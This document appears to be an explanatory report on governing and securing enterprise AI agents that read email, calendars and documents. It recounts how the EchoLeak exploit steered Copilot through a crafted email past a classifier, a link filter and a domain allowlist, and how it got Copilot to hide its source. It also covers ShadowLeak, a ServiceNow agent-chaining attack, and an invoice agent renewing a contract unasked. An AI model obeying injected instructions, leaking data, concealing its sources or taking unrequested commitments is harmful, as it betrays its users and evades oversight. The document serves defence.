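# Governance, testing and incident response for enterprise AI agents that read email, calendars and documents

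## How hostile content can steer an agent that reads company mail

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses steps and uses tools, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, to carry out a task. Many companies now connect agents to their employees' mail, calendars and documents through products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini in Google Workspace, and ChatGPT with a link to Gmail. Anyone can write to a company mailbox, so an agent that reads mail also reads text written by outsiders, and some of that text can change what the agent does next. Governing these agents means deciding which ones to allow, limiting what they can reach, testing and monitoring them, and responding when an outsider has misused one, all of which depend on knowing how the misuse happens.

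### The path of one request

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to "summarise this week's mail from suppliers". The agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so an application built by the vendor fetches the emails and passes them to the model.

The application first assembles a prompt, the text the model will read. The vendor or the company's administrators write the standing instructions at the top, which cover the agent's purpose, its tools and the format of its answers. The application may then add notes from the agent's memory, which stores facts from earlier sessions, such as this manager's preference for amounts in euros. The manager's request comes next.

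The model's first output is usually a short structured instruction to a tool, such as to search the mailbox for messages from certain senders in the last seven days. The application passes the instruction to a connector, the software link through which an agent reads from or acts on a service. The connector presents an access token, a digital credential that lets the agent use the service until the token expires or someone revokes it. The mail service then typically returns whatever the manager could have opened in person. Many products also have a retrieval step, which uses an index to find stored passages close in meaning to the question. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Copilot's retrieval covers the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

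The application adds the suppliers' messages to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may then request more actions, such as opening an attached price list or looking up a purchase order in a shared spreadsheet, and the application adds each result to the same prompt. After a few rounds the model writes its summary, and the manager's browser or mail program displays it, loading any pictures it contains. An agent with more tools could then draft replies or book a meeting. By this point the prompt is one continuous text containing the vendor's instructions, the manager's request and the words of perhaps forty strangers.

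### Prompt injection and its ways in

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it does something its user or operator did not ask for. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions to the model, and indirect when they arrive in content that the agent reads while doing someone else's task. Outsiders normally cannot type to a company's agent, so indirect injection matters most here. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Copilot, assumes an attacker with no account or inside help who can only send the company an email or a document, which was enough for the attack to succeed.

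Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written or altered. Most email is formatted like a web page, so a sender can include text in the message body that is too small or too pale for a person to notice. Web authors also hide text this way. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that about 70% of the injected instructions they collected were in parts of a page that a browser never displays. The sender of a calendar invitation writes its title and description, and many calendars show the entry before the recipient has accepted it. Attachments and shared files can contain comments, hidden columns and document properties, and anyone with editing rights can change a shared file after a colleague has checked it. Images and scanned pages can contain words that the model reads, and the transcript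 of a recorded call includes whatever the caller chose to say.

The sender's address is a poor guide to whether an email is safe, because a message from the finance director may include text forwarded from a stranger. An agent that saves notes to memory can also store an injected instruction and, days later, treat it as the user's preference.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

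Security staff new to prompt injection tend to group it with SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. In the classic attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a form, a carelessly written program pastes it into its own command, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with blanks in it and supply the values separately, so the database never interprets the values as commands.

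In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argued that comparing the two is dangerous because the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. A programmer can make a database engine keep commands separate from data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, and it processes its standing instructions and a supplier's email in the same way. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over incoming content, but none of these measures creates a built-in separation between instructions and data. David C concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that a company should treat what remains as a standing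 risk. If the company cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

This argument is about guarantees and leaves open how often attacks succeed, a rate that marking and training may lower considerably. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which models summarised web pages containing real injected instructions. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when the page was reduced to plain text, but compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The structural cues helped but didn't stop every attack, which is roughly what the NCSC's argument predicts. Gavish (2026), writing for the team that defends Google's workplace assistant, also denied in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is a problem one can "solve" and leave behind.

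The history of SQL injection also worried David C. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind many websites without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and a similar wave of breaches could follow if they design those applications without considering prompt injection.

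### The confused deputy

David C proposed an older idea, the confused deputy, in place of code injection. A deputy is a program that holds authority its callers lack. It becomes confused when a caller gets it to use that authority on the caller's behalf. The supplier-mail agent fits this description closely because it can read the manager's files, while an outsider cannot but can write text that the agent reads.

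Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority is behind each requested action. An agent's model cannot reliably make that check, because the manager's wishes and the outsider's reach it in the same text. David C therefore called the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and emphasized controls outside the model that work the same way whatever it produces. He cited a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no more access than a company would give a stranger. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the purchasing agent from checking a supplier's invoice against the internal order file. Such checks are a large part of why companies want the agent, so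 in practice they look for permission limits that preserve more of its usefulness.

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three things that together let a confused agent leak secrets: access to private data, exposure to malicious content, and a way to send data out. An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave the company through the agent. Sent mail is an obvious channel, but a web request is also one, because the requested address can contain stolen text. A picture in the agent's answer makes the reader's browser send such a request. Removing any one of the three elements prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, cannot reach the model, or never receives the result.

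The rule is a good test for leaks but a poor one for fraud or sabotage. A forged email could still make an agent with no outbound channel tell the purchasing manager that a supplier has changed its bank details. It could also make the agent delete files, if the agent has a tool for that.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), is the best-documented case of all three ingredients occurring together in a workplace product. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The flaw became public on 11 June.

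The EchoLeak attack began with one email from outside the company, which nobody had to open. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, retrieval could pull the email into the prompt along with internal material. The email's instructions then led Copilot to put the most sensitive item it could find inside a web address in its answer. The researchers made the email long and divided it into sections on common office subjects, so that many different questions would retrieve some part of it. According to Ravia, who led the work, an outsider could obtain anything in Copilot's context: the chat history, any document or message Copilot had fetched for the user, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attack did not copy the whole mailbox at once, but Copilot could fetch anything the employee could read. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click"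 because the victim did not have to click anything, although they did have to use Copilot, which its users do routinely.

Several protections stood in the way, and Ravia's account shows each of them giving way to a variation that its designers had not covered.

- A classifier screened incoming content for injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it pass.
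- Copilot removed external links from its answers. The filter recognised the common way of writing a link and missed a less common one.
- The browser would load pictures only from a list of approved domains. Some Microsoft services on that list would fetch an outside address on request, and so carried the data out.
- Copilot normally cited the messages behind an answer. The email asked the reader not to mention it, on grounds of compliance, and Copilot left it out.

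Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send mail by itself. Its outbound channel was the screen where the employee read the answer, so a review that listed only the assistant's tools would have missed it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), said that the flaw was fully mitigated, that customers did not need to do anything, and that it had not been exploited. The official vulnerability record, available through GCVE (2025), includes an assessment from the same week by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both scores are for an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim. They differ mainly because Microsoft counted damage spreading from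 one system to another and the database's analysts did not.

There is no known victim, but that finding rests largely on Microsoft's word, since the company runs the service and Reddy and Gujral worked from published material without repeating the attack. Ravia wrote that, to his team's knowledge, customers could not have prevented the attack through administrator settings or user behaviour.

People disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Ravia presented it as the first zero-click attack on a major AI product that did not depend on particular behaviour by the victim. Willison saw it as an extension of data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Similar flaws have appeared since. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email led ChatGPT's research agent, connected to Gmail, to send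 inbox data to an outside address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim company's network and laptops might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In 2026 Microsoft published another Copilot disclosure flaw, *CVE-2026-42824*, in nearly the same words as EchoLeak, and had again already mitigated it on its side. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reported that in September 2026 the security firm Check Point showed Gmail data passing from one ChatGPT account to another through labels on an internal software store. OpenAI has since closed that channel.

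### Attacks in the wild

All of these were demonstrations in which researchers attacked a real product, told the vendor, and published after the repair. They show that such attacks can work, but not whether criminals use them. The evidence on criminal use comes mostly from public web pages, because nobody can search everyone's mailboxes.

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Its staff searched for well-known injection phrases, used a Gemini model to separate actual attempts from passages that only discussed the subject, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, guidance for AI summaries, and notices telling AI systems to keep out. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some tried to make an assistant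 delete its user's files. The staff judged these crude and mostly the work of individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes. They saw no significant use of the stronger methods that researchers had published in 2025. They found 32% more malicious content in February 2026 than in November 2025, but did not give the counts.

A day earlier, the security company Forcepoint had published a more alarming account, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which described ten live websites with hidden or visible text addressed to AI agents. One specified a $5,000 PayPal payment, one gave a command to delete a directory, and another contained a request for a secret key. Sewani read the shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools and called the technique "actively weaponized". The evidence doesn't fully support these conclusions. The ten cases came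 from a search for four stock phrases, so they don't show how common such attacks are, and Sewani documented no agent that had carried out any of the instructions. Some look like jokes, such as a request for a poem about corn and another for repeated use of the word "cows". The page with the secret key request also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so it may be part of one. The shared wording could come from a toolkit or from people copying a famous phrase.

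Khodayari and colleagues report the counts that Google and Forcepoint left out. In about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, or about 1.2 billion URLs, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, which is roughly eight pages in a million. Site operators had placed four-fifths of these injections, many of them to confuse or turn away web scrapers. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387, of which 13 tried to extract data. Across the whole collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. These results fit Google's reading of the public web better than Forcepoint's.

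The reassuring results of those three searches are not good evidence that mailboxes are safe. All three searches began from known phrases, and the EchoLeak email contained none. An attacker who wants a particular company's data also has little reason to post instructions on a public page when an email is free to send. Evidence since the spring points towards email. In July, Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reported that the email security company Proofpoint had seen criminals on closed forums developing injection tools and advertising them by subscription. In October, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found real phishing emails built to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. At least one established criminal group has gone further against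 a different target. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the group TeamPCP poisoned the descriptions of open-source software packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious code to developers. Criminals are attempting these attacks, but none of these reports names a company that lost data because an outsider's email steered its mail agent, and how often the attacks succeed is unknown.

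### Two terms for reading the evidence

*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, August 2026) describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which a hidden instruction took over an email summariser every time. Khodayari and colleagues had earlier measured a success rate of at most 8%. The results do not conflict, because Gibney's team tested a message they had prepared on a summariser with no defences, while Khodayari's team tested instructions they had found on the web on 13 models.

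Both figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is achieved. They are hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the researchers counted and what goal they set. Getting a model to write an odd sentence in a summary is much easier than getting it to send a contract to an outsider. The unit matters just as much. If each message has an 8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten has a chance of 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, that at least one works. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist close variants, but a persistent attacker can still have a high chance of success when the rate per message is low.

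Determined attackers revise their attacks in light of how a particular defence responds. This is called an adaptive attack, and EchoLeak was one. The researchers' first version needed the employee to click a link. They replaced the link with a picture, which loads without a click, but the browser's list of approved domains blocked it. They then found an approved SharePoint service that would pass the data on, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Finally, they found a service within Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. Tests limited to ordinary links and pictures from unapproved domains would have shown Copilot's link filter and the domain list working, and would have missed the route through Teams.

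## Deciding which agents to allow and who is responsible for them

Because a company cannot rely on a model to ignore an outsider's instructions, it has to choose carefully which agents may read its mail. Security staff find the agents already in use, make sure each has a named owner, record what it can read and do, and rate the harm it could cause. The company can then refuse, restrict or approve each agent.

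### Finding the agents already in use

Employees often connect agents before anyone has approved them. In a survey described in Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 82% of organisations had discovered at least one AI agent or workflow in the past year that was unknown to their security or IT staff. The alliance is an industry body, and the vendor Token Security commissioned the work. Salivio (2026), in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, adds that the 418 respondents were IT and security professionals and that 41% had made such a discovery more than once. Yet 68% believed they had strong visibility into their agents. Both answers can be honest, since a company that searches hard will find more unknown agents. The 82% figure also includes workflows, some of which may never read a stranger's email.

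Other surveys measured different things, so their figures can't be combined into one estimate. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 leaders for the vendor Cequence Security and found that 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The vendor Salt Security surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals about servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A third had found a server that was unauthorised, hidden or misconfigured (ITPro, *AI agents have a mind of their own*), but this figure may include approved servers that were misconfigured.

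Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and 31% reported unapproved tools, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). The article doesn't make clear whether that is 31% of all respondents or only of those whose companies had adopted AI quickly. In September 2026, the NCSC cited a Microsoft figure that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. That figure covers AI tools of every kind, including chatbots with no access to a mailbox. Unapproved agents are clearly common, but nobody has a good count of those that read company mail.

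A search can start with the mail service, where administrators of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace can list the outside applications that employees have allowed into their accounts. That list misses assistants that work in a browser where the employee is already logged in, and AI features that an existing supplier has switched on. Expense claims and supplier contracts will reveal some of these.

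For the rest, the company depends on employees to say what they use. *Shadow IT*, the UK NCSC's guidance on unapproved technology, recommends a no-blame approach, because if someone is punished, their colleagues will stop reporting their own workarounds. It also advises finding out what staff needed and meeting that need another way. A healthcare manager in the Vanson Bourne survey admitted uploading company information to a personal AI app despite understanding the risk, and did not think blocking access was the way forward.

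The search for agents will never be quite complete. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, argued in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) that a team need not begin with a complete inventory. He described an unknown agent as a familiar problem, a new identity with broad credentials and no role. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders published in August, puts an inventory of pilots and live agents first on its checklist. A team can follow both by starting with a list of the agents that read mail and adding others as it finds them. Pilots belong on the list even after they end, since an abandoned one may still hold a working access token.

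### An owner for each agent

In a May 2026 blog post, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC said that before a company connects an agent to real data, it should name who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The NCSC added that these people need both the power and the incentive to intervene.

One person can hold several of these roles, but ownership should not fall to the security team by default. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, while the chief information security officer should own the limits: what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it. This seems right for a mailbox agent. The head of purchasing, for example, knows what the supplier summaries are worth and how much damage a wrong one would do. A security officer who owned the outcome would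 be blamed for any leak but get little credit for the hours saved, and would probably refuse too much. Nandakumara would keep an agent out of production if no one could be named as its owner.

For a product such as Copilot, with thousands of users, it makes little sense to treat every employee's assistant as a separate agent. A workable inventory entry covers one product, one configuration and one group of users. The finance department's Copilot might then have a different owner and different limits from the sales department's. The entry should also list someone who can switch the agent off at night and someone who knows whom the company must notify after a breach.

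### Rating what an agent can reach and what it can finish

OpenAI's guide recommends recording each agent's business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Each action needs its own entry, since permission to use a mail service could cover searching messages, deleting them, sending them outside the organisation or changing the account's settings. The guide then uses three measures to assess risk from this record.

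An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the places it can send information. Its effective blast radius is the harm that could still occur with enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can bring about before a person or another system must make another independent decision.

A purchasing manager's agent could be set up in two ways. The first version only summarises the mailbox, and the window that shows its answers loads no pictures or links from outside. The second can also send replies, and it needs the manager's approval to write to outside addresses but not to colleagues.

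| Measure | Agent that only summarises | Agent that also sends replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The manager's messages and attachments, and the window that shows the answer | The same, plus any email address inside or outside the company |
| Effective blast radius | False or missing information in a summary, and any bad decision the manager bases on it | The same, plus false or confidential messages to colleagues, and outside messages the manager approves by mistake |
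| Maximum completed effect | A false summary on the manager's screen | An email from the manager's real address asking the accounts team to pay a supplier at a new bank account |

The summarising agent's low rating depends on its answer window not loading external images. If it did, the agent's maximum completed effect would be the theft of any message it could fetch, without any human decision. EchoLeak got data out of Copilot this way. Describing an agent as "read-only" is therefore not enough to determine its rating.

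Requiring approval before an agent sends a message also protects less than it appears to. In a similar example from OpenAI, an agent reads customer records and drafts messages. Approval limits what the agent sends, but it cannot undo the reading or block other ways for the data to leave. A manager who approves a reply after reading only the agent's summary is also relying on information an attacker may have written. The manager can make the decision independently by checking something the agent did not supply, for example by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

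None of the three measures accounts for how likely the harm is. OpenAI offers them as a quick aid alongside threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). It gives no data on whether high-rated agents cause more incidents. The measures are still useful for comparing agents, because a reviewer can answer most of the questions from the configuration without guessing how likely harm is.

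### What the provider answers for and what the customer does

A company that builds and runs its own agent is responsible for nearly everything except the model service. Most mailbox agents are run by a provider, which shares responsibility with the customer. According to OpenAI, the provider secures the service and its infrastructure and isolates customers from one another. The customer decides who may use the agent, which data it may read, what authority it has and when a person must approve an action. If the provider stores the access tokens, it must protect them, but the customer must still limit what the tokens give access to.

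EchoLeak was the provider's responsibility, because only Microsoft could repair it. Responsibility is harder to assign in a case involving ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for support tickets and internal requests.

In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, studied ServiceNow's Now Assist agents. These agents can find one another and divide up a task. Three default settings made this possible: the available models supported it, the platform put agents deployed in the same place on one team, and it marked each new agent as available to its teammates. Costello created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in the description of one ticket. When an administrator had a harmless agent process that ticket, the agent enlisted another that could edit records,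 and the contents of a restricted ticket ended up in Costello's. The agents acted with the administrator's privileges, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data out.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that the company emailed customers about the risk, crediting AppOmni, but left the feature on by default. ServiceNow did quickly fix another flaw AppOmni reported, which let an attacker who knew a user's email address impersonate that user.

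Costello argued that customers should have to opt in before ServiceNow's agents can cooperate, and this seems the better arrangement for agents that can change records or send mail. The provider chooses the default for every customer who never looks at the setting, and Costello found that agents often shared a team without users realising it. ServiceNow can reasonably respond that cooperation is part of what customers buy, and that an administrator can require approval for sensitive actions or put agents on separate teams. The account of the risk also comes from a company promoting a product to detect it, and Costello showed what was possible in a test set-up, not an attack on a customer.

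The case also shows that companies should measure reach for the whole group of agents that can call on one another. The ticket-sorting agent could reach little on its own, but as part of a team it could reach whatever its teammates' tools could, subject to the permissions of whoever had started it. A company that rated each agent separately would have approved the sorting agent without much thought. Companies should test the group with the permissions of the most privileged person likely to start it.

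Nandakumara says the vendor is "never the answer" to who is accountable when an agent causes harm. That may be good advice for a company planning its defences, but it confuses accountability for using an agent with the ability to repair it. Customers have the most influence over repairs before they sign a contract. The trade body techUK (2026) argued that most organisations buy their AI, so the purchase is one of their most important points of control. A buyer can ask which agent features are on by default, what notice the provider gives before changing them, and which reported behaviours it would fix and which it would call intended.

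### How cautious to be

Australia's cyber agency and five partners from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK gave the most cautious of the main advice in May 2026. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the dangers into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work needs. The agencies' examples include an email assistant that can write to any inbox.
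- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover an agent that misreads its goal, finds a harmful shortcut or follows an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, through which one failure can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component or decision caused an action.

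The ServiceNow case fits at least three of these, so the categories work better as a checklist than as a way of sorting agents. The agencies' firmest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

OpenAI places no such restriction on sensitive work, but it advises companies to start with a clearly defined purpose and narrow access, and to consider expanding once there is evidence that the limits hold. Before each expansion, a company should describe how the agent could fail or be abused, confirm that someone has approved the added authority, and check that monitoring and recovery still work.

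Both positions allow an agent's role to grow, since the agencies also recommend a phased rollout with "progressively increasing access and autonomy", but the agencies would limit that growth to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under OpenAI's approach, a mail agent with a good record could eventually handle contracts.

The NCSC, which co-wrote the joint guidance, bases the limit on whether a company can tolerate the remaining risk, as David C did for prompt injection. Under the more practical test in its May blog post, an agent is not ready for deployment if the company cannot understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. In August the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. It recommended that companies first assess how much autonomy a system needs, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic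 AI Systems* reported.

Each adviser has an interest in the advice it gives. OpenAI earns more when companies give its agents more work, and its statement that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome is convenient for a supplier. The agencies exist to prevent attacks and lose nothing when a company goes without a useful tool. One of the American co-authors, the NSA, has a mission that includes protecting national security systems and the defence industry (NSA, 2026). A weapons manufacturer should therefore probably give the joint guidance more weight than a furniture retailer, although the agencies wrote it for industry generally. Neither document includes a study comparing companies that followed its advice with companies that did not.

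### Whether a mailbox agent can be low-risk and non-sensitive

Taken literally, the agencies' condition rules out giving an agent access to an ordinary employee's whole mailbox, because a few years of mail will usually contain contracts, salary details, medical notes to a manager and password-reset links. The agencies also warn that phishing emails could cause a mail-monitoring agent to download malware, so monitoring mail isn't obviously low-risk either.

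Applying the condition only to an agent's task, and not to the data it can reach, would conflict with the agencies' advice on least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Summarising trade newsletters is a harmless task, but an agent doing it needs only a folder of newsletters, not a mailbox that also holds contracts. It could meet the condition if it had access to that folder alone and no way to send anything. An agent that reads a shared address for questions about opening hours could also meet it, although members of the public will sometimes send unrequested personal details.

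The guidance is not entirely consistent on this point. It criticises a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the users who ask, which suggests that the narrower access would be acceptable. Yet even that access can expose sensitive information, since a single executive's calendar can reveal a merger. The guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which would have little purpose if agents were never involved in them. It gives no test for "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". The most sensible reading is that the condition is a strong default. A company that connects an agent to its employees' full mailboxes departs from that default, and the agent's owner should sign a record of the reasons and the harm the company has accepted.

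### Refusing, restricting or approving

It makes sense to refuse an agent if it has no owner, if nobody can stop it quickly, or if even one disclosure would be intolerable. The last reason would keep agents out of mailboxes used for a secret acquisition or a harassment investigation, however well they had worked elsewhere. Refusal works better when the company offers an alternative, because staff who are only told no may turn to a personal account. The alternative doesn't have to involve AI. The six agencies suggest asking whether the company could reduce or drop a repetitive process, and an ordinary mail rule can move invoices into a folder without treating their text as instructions.

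Most mailbox agents will probably be restricted. For the purchasing manager, a company might allow the agent to summarize supplier mail, with external images blocked, and to draft replies that the manager sends. Restrictions should depend on the task as well as the action. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked it to make. A spending cap would not stop it, so the company needs a separate approval for new commitments.

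Full approval means the agent may finish its defined task without a person checking each step. It should be based on red-team tests, in which authorised people or programs attack the agent as the company has configured it, and it should have an expiry date.

### What the standards add

Each of the main standards helps with part of the decision about whether a particular agent should read a particular mailbox, but none settles it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It is most useful for setting up the process and deciding who takes part. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics as a formal management system that an outside auditor can certify. A certificate is evidence that the supplier has an organised process, but not that the supplier's agent resists prompt injection.

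OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has an entry on "excessive agency" that helps with rating harm. It distinguishes between agents with too many functions, overly broad permissions, and too much freedom to act unsupervised, and each problem calls for a different restriction. The six agencies caution that OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP has since published a separate list for agentic applications.

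EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and the NCSC recommends it as a starting point for agents too. It is probably the most useful of the four for buyers, because they can ask a supplier to show how it meets each requirement.

### When to decide again

An approval covers the agent as it was on the day of the review. In a hypothetical example from the joint guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent.

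OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. A supplier can cause such a change without any action by the customer. For example, an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and OpenAI advises blocking the new action until the responsible owner has reviewed it. A new model should also trigger a review, because earlier tests measured the old model's behaviour. Other triggers should include a changed default, a security incident, a new group of users and the departure of the owner.

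Some changes will happen without notice, so the company also needs to compare its inventory with the agents running on a regular schedule. The six agencies recommend making this comparison and denying access to any agent missing from the inventory. For a mailbox agent, the reviewer can check whether anyone still uses it and, if nobody does, revoke its access token and delete its stored memory.

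## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

Once a company has approved an agent for a task, it should give the agent only the access that task requires, a principle known as least privilege. This takes more work for an agent than for a new employee, because an agent can search thousands of documents in minutes and the company can't rely on it to ignore irrelevant ones. The work starts with the company's existing file permissions, because an agent usually inherits them.

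### Files shared too widely

Employees can often open far more files than they know about. Someone may have shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company to get it to one colleague. For years this did little harm because nobody went looking. An agent's retrieval step can find the spreadsheet as soon as someone asks about pay, or when the agent reads an outsider's email containing instructions to look for it.

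The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies list least privilege for every role among the measures a company should have in place before it introduces an agent. Their list doesn't mention overshared files, but the principle applies to them too. An administrator can list the files and sites open to the whole company or to anyone with a link, start with payroll, legal and contract material, and ask each owner whether the sharing is still necessary. This review is slow in a large company, so where the product allows it, the administrator can keep unreviewed sites out of the agent's search index in the meantime.

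### An identity for the agent

If an agent signs in as the employee, the mail server's records show only the employee, and the server can't apply separate rules to the agent. OpenAI recommends giving the agent an identity that is separate from any employee's but linked to the person it is working for. Each request can then show who asked, which program is acting and for what task. An administrator can block the agent from doing things the employee may do, such as deleting mail, and can shut the agent out without locking out the employee. The six agencies also want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, because an attacker who steals a key shared by several agents can pose as any of them.

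Identity checks don't establish that the user wanted an action. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) describes a staff member who has signed in properly and has permission to send mail. An injected instruction makes the staff member's agent send a message to an attacker, and every identity check passes.

### The employee's rights or narrower ones

Giving an agent its own company-wide rights is often the quickest way to make it work for everybody, but it can also produce the agencies' two examples of excessive access, a calendar bot that sees everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A junior employee could then ask the calendar bot about the chief executive's Thursday and get details that the calendar's own permissions would have blocked. This is also a confused deputy problem, except that the request comes from a colleague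 rather than an outsider.

Giving the agent the same rights as the person making the request fixes that problem. The calendar bot sees only the meetings that person could see, and the email assistant writes only where that person may write. But the agent then has all of that person's access, including to eight-year-old mail unrelated to the request. It is better to allow an action only if both the employee's rights and a narrower list for the task permit it. The calendar bot might see the employee's own entries but only the free and busy times of colleagues, and the email assistant might only save drafts in the employee's own mailbox.

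Commercial permission systems often can't express limits this fine. *OAuthHub* (2026) examines 62 apps from Google's Marketplace that use OAuth, the standard way for a user to let an app into an account. TripIt, which organises travel plans, gets access to all of a user's emails and mail settings, although it needs only the transport and accommodation details. WellyBox gets the same access to find receipts. Google's permissions are so coarse that these apps have to fetch raw mail and filter it themselves. A company can work around this by using an ordinary mail rule to copy supplier messages into a separate mailbox and connecting the agent only to that mailbox.

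Some tasks have no single narrowest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) covers the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, there are two or more sets of permissions that are each as narrow as the task allows but permit different operations. The figure for Google is 3.2%. For these tasks, an administrator has to choose which unneeded operations to allow. Microsoft's privilege scale is little help, since it gives the same level to one grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request data or an action) and another that reaches 11. Comparing the operations themselves is safer. For an agent that reads strangers' mail, the set with fewer ways to send or change things is usually better.

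The same applies to the agent's tools. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents take more privilege than they need, includes a set of email tools ranked by how much access they give. The lowest reports message counts without opening any messages, and the highest offers unrestricted access with bulk operations and mass sending. The higher tools are more convenient because they cover more by default, whereas the lower ones need explicit details for every call. If a task needs only a narrow tool, the company should remove the broader ones rather than rely on the model not to use them.

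### Tokens that expire with the task

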